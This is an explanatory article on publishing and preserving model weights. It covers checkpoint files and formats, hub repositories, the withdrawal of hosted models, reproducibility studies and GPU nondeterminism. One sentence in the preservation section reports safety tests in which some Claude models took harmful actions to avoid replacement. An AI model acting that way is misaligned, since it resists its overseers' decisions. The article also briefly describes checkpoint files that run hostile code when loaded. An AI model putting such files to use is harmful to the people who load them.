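# Open distribution of model weights: long-term availability and safe loading of checkpoints

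## What a model checkpoint is and how it is shared

Open distribution of model weights means publishing a trained machine-learning model as files that anyone can download, instead of offering it only through a website or a paid service. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. A large language model has billions of them, and its developers store them as named arrays called tensors. A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, that holds a model's weights at one moment. Training usually produces many checkpoints, and developers normally release the last one.

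Anyone who keeps a copy of a checkpoint's files can run that exact version years later, even if the developer has since replaced it. A hosted service does not guarantee this. Loading a checkpoint can also be dangerous, because some widely used formats let the file's maker include code that runs as soon as someone loads the file.

*Loading models*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing models, distinguishes a model's architecture from its checkpoints. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and the arithmetic inside each layer, and a checkpoint is one set of weights for that architecture. For example, BERT, an early language model from Google, is an architecture, and "bert-base-uncased" is one checkpoint for it. People often use "model" and "checkpoint" interchangeably, but a weights file is of little use alone because the numbers don't specify what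 to compute with them.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Researchers have proposed many competing standards for what makes a model "open". In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set most of them aside and focus on whether outsiders have the weights. They define a closed model as one that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may involve several language models, filters on their inputs and outputs, and other components. Their example is ChatGPT in a browser. Outsiders can use such a system only through its owner's service.

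The developer of an open-weight model provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbers), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Running the model here means obtaining the probability it assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Uploading only a weights file does not meet this definition. The definition sets no condition on the licence, so a model whose terms forbid commercial use can still qualify.

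Michaelov and colleagues describe the most open models as those that also include the training data, the training code and checkpoints from different stages of training. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are examples of this category, which is often called "fully open". These additions aren't needed to run the model, but some research depends on them. For example, a scientist needs the training data to check whether it contained a test question.

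Someone who has a model's files may still be unable to use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between release and access. It estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least 810 gigabytes of graphics-chip memory to load at its original precision, which meant about $300,000 of chips at early 2025 prices. A model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. How useful a published checkpoint is in practice depends a good deal on its size, although a small laboratory may be able to afford hardware in ten years that it cannot afford today.

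### Where the files are

A hub is a website that hosts model files for download. Hugging Face has been the main hub for open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download history. Each model's files are kept in a folder called a repository. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a security tool developer scanned every public model repository on the site on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389. Hugging Face's own counter, on its *Models* page, showed a similar 3,192,960 in late October. The company had reported more than 2 million public models for 2025.

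These are counts of folders, and the number of distinct models is lower. The October page, for example, listed a recent model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and two conversions of it uploaded by other users. Such copies are common on the hub. They may keep a model available after its developer has removed the original, but they also raise a safety concern because the person who made the copy may be a stranger.

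Other hubs work differently. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares five, including Kaggle Models, which absorbed Google's TensorFlow Hub in 2023. Instead of storing models centrally, PyTorch Hub fetches a script from the developer's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the script builds the model.

### What a model folder contains

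*Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) lists the contents of a typical model folder on Hugging Face: a README file, several small settings files, one or more large files containing the weights, and sometimes Python code. The purpose of each file is easiest to see by following the software that loads the model, usually Transformers, a free library that Hugging Face maintains.

Loading begins with `config.json`, a short text file that records the shape of the model, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The library uses this file to select the matching architecture from its own code and build a model of that shape, filled with random numbers. If the file is missing, the library cannot build the model until the user works out the settings from a technical report or from the dimensions of the tensors.

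The library then loads the weights, typically from `model.safetensors`, and uses each tensor's name to put it in the right place in the skeleton. Without this step the model still runs, but its output is meaningless. Developers often split a big model across several files, called shards, and add an index that maps each tensor to the shard containing it. In one example from Hugging Face's documentation, the index covers about 16 gigabytes of weights in four shards. If the index is lost, a user can rebuild it by inspecting the shards, and someone with enough knowledge could rewrite any of the other supporting files in the folder. A lost shard can almost never be recreated, because its weights came from a training run that outsiders can almost never repeat.

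The tokenizer files define how to convert a user's text into the integers that the model takes as input. `tokenizer.json` holds the vocabulary, and `tokenizer_config.json` records settings such as the maximum input length and the special markers the model expects. In an example from *Models*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, the sentence "Hello, I'm a single sentence!" becomes a list of integers that starts with 101, 8667 and 117. The tokenizer adds 101 to mark the beginning of the text because the model saw that marker throughout training. Without the tokenizer, the user cannot give the model text. The wrong tokenizer can be worse than none, because 8667 may stand for a different word in another vocabulary, and the model will process it without raising an error.

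Models built for conversation also need a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with markers showing where each speaker begins and ends. The template is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or in a file of its own. The markers learned in training vary between models, even between chat models of the same size such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, chat models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. This failure is easy to miss because the model still loads and answers, and a user who has never seen it work properly may conclude that it was always poor.

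Another settings file, `generation_config.json`, specifies whether the model should pick each token at random from the likely ones, how much randomness to allow, and which marker ends a reply. Without this file, the library uses general defaults, so the same weights may produce noticeably different text. The README, or model card, describes the model's purpose and limits for human readers, and the software can run the model without it.

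Some folders include Python files because the architecture is too new or too unusual for Transformers to have its own code for it. The library needs these files to build the model, so the user has to agree to run a stranger's code to load it.

The folder does not contain a complete definition of the model. jifengwu2k points out that the definition is split between the configuration file and the library's code, and that tensor names are only conventions until code interprets them. Even an intact folder therefore depends on software kept elsewhere, which its maintainers may change or abandon.

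### Revisions and hashes

Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, a system for tracking changes to files. Every change an owner makes produces a new revision, a recorded state of the whole folder, to which Git assigns a long commit identifier. Users can request a model by that identifier, by a tag (a label such as "v2.0.1") or by the name of a branch (a line of development). Only the commit identifier always refers to the same files, because an owner can move a tag and a branch name refers to the newest revision on that branch. Someone who names no revision gets the current state of the main branch, so two people who run the same line of code a month apart may load different models.

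A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. In practice, it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Hugging Face stores files under their hashes, using SHA-256 for large files such as weights, according to its *Hub Python Library documentation*. A researcher who recorded the hash of a weights file can later use it to check whether a copy from any source is identical to the original, but not whether the original was harmless.

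### Two ways to sort file formats

While a model is running, it exists as objects in the computer's memory. Serialisation writes such an object to a file, and deserialisation rebuilds the object from that file. Digregorio and colleagues studied how five popular machine-learning frameworks do this and drew two distinctions between the formats.

Checkpoint formats differ in how they represent the model. A code-based format serialises program objects directly. The main example is pickle, Python's built-in format, whose files are small programs that run when someone loads them. A data-based format stores a description of the model, for instance as structured text, and the loading software builds the model from it.

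Checkpoint files also differ in what they contain. A self-contained file has everything needed to restore the model with a single loading command, while a weights-only file has just the parameter values, so the user must get the architecture from somewhere else.

The table applies both distinctions to common files. PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow are frameworks for building and running models. ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors and GGUF (a single-file format for running models locally) to future work, so the rows for those two formats extend their definitions.

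| File | How it represents the model | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, whole model | Code-based (pickle) | Self-contained, except for custom classes |
| PyTorch, weights | Code-based (pickle) | Weights only |
| Keras `.keras` archive | Data-based, though it can embed Python code | Self-contained |
| Keras weights file | Data-based | Weights only |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data-based | Self-contained |
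| TensorFlow training checkpoint | Data-based | Weights only |
| ONNX | Data-based, with a limited set of operations | Self-contained |
| safetensors | Data-based | Weights only |
| GGUF | Data-based | Self-contained, if the running program knows the architecture |

The PyTorch weights file in the second row is stored as a program, even when the only data it holds is numbers. Such files, which often end in `.bin`, `.pth` or `.ckpt`, were long the normal way to publish a model, and many older checkpoints exist only in this format.

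A data-based format is not necessarily safe. TensorFlow's developers describe SavedModel as insecure for models from untrusted sources, because the description in the file can call for harmful operations, and Digregorio and colleagues found ways to run hostile code through Keras archives. The narrower term "data-only" describes a format that stores values and descriptions but no instructions for the loader to run. Safetensors is the clearest example. Its users still need code for the architecture, so they must trust whoever supplies that code instead, as the same researchers observe of weights-only files generally.

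### What it takes to use an old model

To run a model from some years ago, a user has to obtain the file, which may no longer be available even if it was once published. Michaelov and colleagues write that open weights make stable versions possible, but that a developer can still update a model or a hub can stop offering it. They advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and to keep a copy if they can. The user also has to know that the file is the right revision, with the same tokenizer and settings, and a name on a web page is weak evidence of that. Finally, the user has to open the file without running untrusted code. This last requirement can conflict with the first two, because the only surviving copy of an old checkpoint may be a pickle file from an unknown account.

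## Hosted models that change or are withdrawn

A researcher who studies a hosted model cannot keep a copy of it. The researcher's program sends text to an endpoint, an address on a company's service, and receives text in reply. The company can change the model while keeping its name, or switch a version off. A change is harder to notice than a withdrawal, because requests still succeed and the answers still look plausible.

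Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of whether a number is prime. According to Michaelov and colleagues, performance differed by up to 60% between versions. This shows that the behaviour of a model offered under one name can change a great deal in three months, though one narrow test cannot show that the later versions were worse in general. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 comparison.

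OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex, its model for writing program code, drew the most complaints from researchers. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that OpenAI announced on a Monday that support would end by Thursday. It found 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts and considered that an undercount. In response to the complaints, OpenAI offered researchers access through an application form, for a limited but unspecified time, and advised everyone else to move to GPT-3.5. Switching models was little help in checking an old result, because a failure to reproduce it could mean either that the models differ or that the original paper was wrong.

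### The versioning problem

Michaelov and colleagues call the general difficulty the versioning problem. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A study supports claims about later runs of a model only if the model's name still refers to the same system.
2. For closed models it often doesn't. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly and has not always announced the changes. GPT-4o had three dated versions when they wrote, and the version that users got by default could change with each release.
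3. A new version may behave quite differently from the old one. Even if a developer only adds training data from similar sources, a model's performance can shift abruptly and in ways nobody can predict.
4. A fixed version solves this only while its owner keeps it running, and owners retire old versions.
5. A fixed version that is still running may give different output on different hardware or software, or after quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits). Owners of closed models rarely disclose these details.

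They conclude that findings about a closed model apply reliably only to the particular runs in the study. Many of the findings probably still hold after an update, but a reader has no good way to tell which ones. The fifth step also applies to open-weight models, although their users can at least record the details and publish them.

How much this matters depends on the research's purpose. Michaelov and colleagues consider the versioning problem together with two others. The "credit assignment problem" is that outsiders cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from the language model or from other parts of the service, such as hidden instructions, a filter or a web search. The "information restriction problem" is that a closed service returns text but not the probabilities or internal states behind it. The table gives their verdicts.

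| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
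| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; this may also take training data or code |

In the first two rows, the result remains valid after the model is withdrawn. For example, anyone can still check a mathematical proof that the model wrote. Michaelov and colleagues make another exception for research on how AI products affect people, which should generally use the products people actually use.

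One objection is that closed models are often the most capable, so a field that avoids them would study second-best systems. Critics of research on closed models reply that a high score from one can serve as evidence that a task is possible, and as an unstable upper benchmark for other models, but is not a sufficient reason to build a study on that model.

A provider could reduce the versioning problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving users reason to trust that it does both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that meets these conditions. Until one does, they advise authors to report the approximate version and the date of each run, so that readers at least know when they should definitely not expect the same behaviour.

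### Attempts to repeat published studies

The broadest test comes from software engineering. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat studies from two leading 2024 conferences that used OpenAI's models. At ICSE, the larger conference, a keyword search matched 109 of 425 articles, and 78 of those reported relevant experiments. From ASE, they took only the seven papers whose code and data had earned a badge from the ACM, a professional society for computing. Most of these 85 papers were ruled out before anyone could run their experiments.

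| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Reported relevant experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Seemed to supply complete, working code and data | 18 |
| Were complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until it had spent $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the 95% range of its own results. In one of the two partial successes, a tool for reading computer logs, 25 of 32 figures fell within that range. In the other, about two-thirds did.

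Withdrawn models explain only a small part of this record. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little to use. Among the 18 more promising papers, Angermeir and colleagues list five (28%) that were affected by withdrawn models, although their text says "at least four". Two of the five were among the studies the team could still run in part. The other three had at least one further obstacle each, such as faulty code. Keeping every OpenAI model online would therefore not have been enough to make many more of these papers reproducible. However, withdrawal was the only obstacle that Angermeir and colleagues consider specific to commercial models, and researchers could not have prevented it by managing their code and data better.

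Changes between versions may have done more damage, but their effects are harder to isolate. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time. Angermeir and colleagues got between 45.6% and 55.3%. The original paper did not record which GPT-4 version it used, so the gap could come from a different version or from another difference in the setup. Ten of the 18 papers gave no exact version in their code.

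Another paper tested whether extra information in a prompt helps a model summarise code. Most of its experiments used a Codex model that OpenAI had withdrawn, so Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5. The technique still helped slightly for Java, but for Python and PHP it now did worse than the simpler method it was meant to improve on, which changed the paper's practical advice. They suspect that their version of GPT-3.5 was newer and needed different prompting.

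These results cover one provider and two conferences, and the team repeated only parts of some studies to save money. A smaller case shows that the same problem can quickly affect open-weight models. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used one commercial service to ask open models to identify the rules and conditions in a written prompt, and checked whether repeated requests gave the same answer. The tests ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. When Sarkar queried the service again on 17 August, about ten weeks later, it no longer offered ten of the fifteen models named in the study.

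The provider had retired them in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July. The ten include some models that Sarkar had tried without much success or had only probed as substitutes. Four of the eight models in the main results were gone, as were four of the five substitutes.

One of the lost models was gemma3:12b, a Google model with published weights. It ranked second in the main results and was the reference point for the tests on real-world prompts. Anyone with suitable hardware can still run the published weights, so Sarkar's statement that half the ranking now rests on subjects "nobody can re-examine" is too strong for this model. But they cannot confirm that they are repeating the same experiment, because Sarkar requested the model by name and could not verify which weights the service used. The service might have run a quantised copy or used different settings, and if a local run gave different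 results, nobody could tell why.

If a host changes or withdraws an open-weight model, a researcher can move to another host or to a private copy, which closed models don't allow. But to continue the same experiment, the researcher also needs to know exactly what the first host was running. This qualifies the claim by Michaelov and colleagues that services hosting open-weight models resolve the versioning problem.

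Withdrawal can also prevent researchers from checking their own work for mistakes. An earlier version of Sarkar's study described models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, as inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the study's software cancelled any request after 60 seconds, which may have been too short for models that reason at length before answering. By then the provider had retired the DeepSeek model, so Sarkar could not test this explanation and withdrew the finding. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made it possible to keep most of the other analyses. Sarkar recommends treating such outputs, with their dates, as the primary record of any work on a hosted model.

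### Retirement policies in late 2026

Companies now give much longer notice than OpenAI gave for Codex. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and the company reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Its schedule doesn't always seem to match the policy. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions on 14 January 2027, only three months later.

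Under its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The notice is often close to that minimum. The company announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and switched the model off on 30 November. The policy lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models.

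Google's approach is less predictable. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access one month before that date. The December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave only the earliest possible shutdown dates for some models, about a year after their release. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, but said the models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". By early November, a third-party tracker listed a shutdown date of 1 December for *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The September restriction was nearly as bad for reproducibility as a shutdown, because the original researchers could still query the model but an independent team that had never used it could not do so to check their work.

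Longer notice helps researchers finish a project but does little for people who read the paper later. The GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Some versions last longer, such as a GPT-4o version from August 2024 that will have run for 29 months. But if a paper takes a year to go from experiment to publication, its model may have only a few months left when the paper comes out.

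Dated versions, often called snapshots, address the other failure, in which a model changes under the same name. OpenAI has said that it won't change a dated version in ways that affect its output. Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well this holds in practice, and they couldn't test it because so few papers had recorded a dated version. A snapshot also keeps only part of the system constant. In an October 2026 update to its programming interface, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's replies are. A program that moves to the new interface can't set it, even for an older model.

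Governments can also interrupt access, and a notice period does not protect users when this happens. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, US export controls blocked access to the two models from mid-June 2026. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored access with a new classifier to block attempts at exploits, so users got back models with the same names in a changed system.

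### Whether outsiders can identify the model

A promise to keep a model version stable would be more useful if users could check it. One low-effort check is to compare the token counts that many services report for billing. Two models with the same tokenizer should divide any text into the same number of tokens, apart from a constant difference if one service adds hidden instructions. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether matching counts could show that two endpoints serve models from the same family.

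Chen sent 30 texts, including English, Chinese, program code and emoji, to both endpoints in each of 24 pairs. For each text, Chen subtracted one endpoint's count from the other's. A pair's score was the share of texts that had the most common difference, so a score of 1 meant that the difference was the same for every text. Chen used half the pairs to choose a cut-off score of 0.725 and kept the other half to test it.

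The method made no mistakes on the first 12 pairs but did much worse on the 12 new ones. Six of the new pairs were unusable because services limited the number of requests, left out the token counts or refused the connection. Of the other six, the method correctly separated both pairs of unrelated models but recognised only two of the four related pairs. One of the pairs it missed was two DeepSeek V4 models, which scored 0.43. With so few cases, the true recognition rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

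The perfect scores are just as discouraging for a researcher worried about silent changes. Ministral 3B and Ministral 8B, two models of very different size from the French developer Mistral, scored exactly 1, so a service could swap one for the other without the token counts revealing it. A dishonest service could also report false counts.

Other methods examine a model's output. Chen's review describes some that use questions designed to draw distinctive answers, and one that prompts the model for numbers at the edge of its knowledge. An earlier study in the review tested identification methods on 30 language models and on real services, and found important limits. Many methods for establishing a model's origin also need a reference copy or special access. The published weights of an open-weight model serve as a reference copy that any user can compare with a hosted version. For a closed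 model, an outsider can usually only compare current answers with saved ones.

That comparison is difficult because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. In Sarkar's study, the average overlap between the structures a model returned for identical requests ranged from 96% for the most consistent model to 39% for the least. Sarkar notes that a silent update would have looked the same as this ordinary variation. With enough repeated tests, an outsider may be able to show that an endpoint has changed, but it is much harder to show that it hasn't, and in practice users of closed models have to rely on what the company tells them.

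### Keeping or releasing retired weights

A company can stop serving a model without deleting its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model that sees significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests. It also cites safety tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement. Anthropic says it still retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

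In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the commitment as going beyond anything seen from other AI labs, but said that practical access to old models was still missing. This is the main gap for reproducibility, because nobody outside the company can run tests on the stored weights today or verify that they are intact. Storing the weights does keep future access possible, whereas deleting them would not. The commitment also lapses if Anthropic closes.

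Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to others through its API on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to approve requests liberally, but makes no similar commitment for other models. As of early December 2026, Anthropic said only that it hoped to make past models publicly available again "at some point". After OpenAI shuts down a model, some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. Both arrangements leave the decision about access with the company, as the Codex access programme did.

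Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich could no longer rerun their own published study when OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003. The essay *AI Model History is Being Lost* discusses several of the broader remedies they proposed in 2024. Companies could provide old models on request, with users paying the cost and the law protecting companies from penalties for offering outdated systems. A public body or another third party could also host retired models for everyone. According to the essay, there would probably not be enough demand to pay for such a host, and a company could refuse access to a critic, such as a journalist working on an exposé.

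The essay considers publishing the retired weights the best option for preservation. The company would no longer control who can run a model or for how long. Users would still lack any hidden instructions and filters that had surrounded the model, but the weights are what matter for most of the research goals in the table above.

Persuading companies to do this is difficult. An old model may still contain techniques that would help competitors, and early models often had weak safeguards or reproduced copyrighted text, which creates legal and reputational risks. According to the essay, companies would gain little in return, and many retired models would be too large for ordinary computers, though size would be less of an obstacle for a university or an archive. Outsiders can train a substitute of similar design, as the research group EleutherAI did with GPT-Neo, but its weights would differ,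 so it can't be used to establish how the original model would have answered.

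## What identical weights do and do not reproduce

Publishing a model's weights removes the versioning problem, because a saved file doesn't change. But running the same file again can still produce different text. Whether this matters depends on what the researcher is trying to repeat, so it helps to separate four levels of reproducibility.

| Level | What has to match | Do published weights secure it? |
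|---|---|---|
| Same output | The same input gives the same text, and the numbers behind it agree to the last bit | Only if the hardware, software and server load also match, or special software compensates |
| Same distribution | Over many runs, each possible answer comes up about as often as before | Nearly, if the tokenizer, chat template and settings are also the same |
| Same finding | The study's conclusion holds when someone repeats it | Usually, if the effect is larger than the numerical noise |
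| Same model retrained | Training from scratch produces the same model | No |

Reproduction can fail at one level and still succeed at the others. For example, two laboratories may get differently worded answers to most questions on a test but agree on which of two models scores higher.

### Why one file gives different text

Chat services usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same input normally differ. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. The same input should then always give the same text, but it often doesn't.

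The underlying cause is rounding. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of additions therefore changes the total:

- (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each 1 disappears in the rounding.
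- 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, because the two 1s combine into a number large enough to count.

A single number inside a language model is often the sum of thousands of products. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, splits such a sum among many processing units and then combines their partial totals. How it splits the sum determines the order of the additions.

Researchers disagree about why the order varies. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads, in which case the order would depend on which unit finishes first. This common explanation is mostly wrong for text generation, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical bits every time. The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server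 processes together, does change. The software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, and a user can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the same request may produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

Moving to another machine introduces further differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that software libraries choose different routines for each type of GPU. The circuits that multiply matrices also round in undocumented ways that vary between chip generations. Using a different number of GPUs or a new software version can also change the order of additions.

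Most of these differences have no visible effect, because the most probable token is usually well ahead of the next. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The chosen word becomes part of the input for every later step, so the rest of the answer can change too. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it handled requests one at a time and in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch another usually followed almost at once.

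Near ties between the two most probable tokens are common enough to affect most long answers. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million positions in text from three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At about 1% of positions, the leading token was less than roughly 10% more probable than the runner-up, in relative terms. Switching between GPU types in bfloat16 typically changed the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6%, so an answer of several hundred tokens has a good chance of including a point where the next token depends on the GPU type. More precise arithmetic makes such flips rarer but does not eliminate them, because ten times the precision reduces them only about tenfold.

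### How often outputs change

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

In tests by Cooper and colleagues on three generations of Nvidia GPU, changing the hardware had a larger effect than changing the batch. The text differed between at least two of the three generations for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. On a single type of GPU, changing only the batch altered up to 25% of texts.

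Differently worded outputs often still reach the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that changing only the server's load altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

Some apparent hardware effects come from changes in the prompt. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompts change if a test runs past midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make as many as 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs. Repeating an old study with this template requires setting the date to the original one, which the researchers may not have recorded.

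### The cost of identical output

One way to make outputs more reproducible is to calculate in a 32-bit format. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the model's output differed between combinations on more than 90% of the problems in one mathematics test, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. To save memory, their LayerCast method stores most weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation.

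Batch-invariant computation adds the numbers for each request in the same order, regardless of what else is in the batch. With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used free programs for serving models, now offer it as an option, but they can't use their fastest routines with it. Gond and colleagues found that when just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed identical output, SGLang's total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Their system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a mismatch. Requests that don't need identical output skip the check.

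Two other recent systems avoid much of the slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but stop the batch from affecting which ones the software selects. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that keeps the batch shape constant.

| Method | Models | What it keeps the same | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 32-bit arithmetic (Yuan and colleagues) | Four models, 7–8 billion weights | Nearly all texts, across GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes | About twice the memory and time of bfloat16 |
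| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Same | Nearly all texts, across the same conditions | 34% less memory than full 32-bit |
| First batch-invariant version (Thinking Machines Lab) | Qwen3-8B | Output across batches | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests, after improvements |
| Built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang (Xin and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B | Output across batches | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token |
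| Detent (Xin and colleagues) | Same | Output across batches | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token |
| Fixed batch shape (*BlockLock*) | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | Output across runs with that shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |

The tests used different models and workloads, so their overheads are only roughly comparable. Still, the overhead of producing identical output on one type of machine has clearly fallen a lot since 2025, and a laboratory that wants identical output can probably accept it.

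Old checkpoints are harder to reproduce because people will eventually run them on chips that don't exist yet. Batch invariance alone doesn't make different types of GPU produce identical results. Cooper and colleagues address this with ReproFuse, which fixes the order of additions in the model's largest calculations and uses only arithmetic that an international standard defines exactly. Those calculations gave identical bits on all three GPU generations. The complete texts matched in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth, the text differed on one problem. The method should in principle work on other makers' chips, but Cooper and colleagues have not tested this. It also wouldn't reproduce an old answer generated with ordinary routines, because those added the numbers in a different order.

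### When the finding survives

Few studies depend on the exact wording of an answer. Most depend more on the distribution of answers, which numerical noise affects only slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights while varying the other prompts in the batch. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Random sampling therefore doesn't remove the effect of numerical noise, although averaging over many samples reduces it.

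In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the DeepSeek model's accuracy with greedy decoding on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations. A five-point lead over another model on a single run of AIME could therefore reverse on a different GPU. When they instead averaged over 64 sampled answers to each problem, the standard deviation across six configurations was below 1 point for every model they tested. A larger test also reduced the variation, and with greedy decoding on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was only about 1 point. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting averages and error bars over several sampled runs, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

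Mistakes in the software around the weights can do far more damage than rounding. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running a downloaded copy of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on vLLM. The test counted valid tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside function. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 and the downloaded copy produced 218. Much of the gap came from how vLLM applied the chat template. For example, it dropped the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. After Moonshot changed the template on Hugging Face, the count rose to about 1,000 with the same weights. A researcher who had recorded only the hash of the weights file could not have told the broken setup from the repaired one.

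Commercial hosts of open-weight models have similar problems. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and other companies' versions of its models, and traces many of the complaints the company received to wrong sampling settings. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and found a 9.5-point gap between the best and worst on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, so some of the gap could be noise. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that hosts may also quantise or fine-tune a model without changing its name.

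*DiFR* (2025) compared a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B with five services offering the same model. It used 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 and measured how far each service's tokens departed from the local copy's predictions. A large departure shows that something differs, but the cause may be harmless, such as a different version of the chat template.

### Research that requires weights

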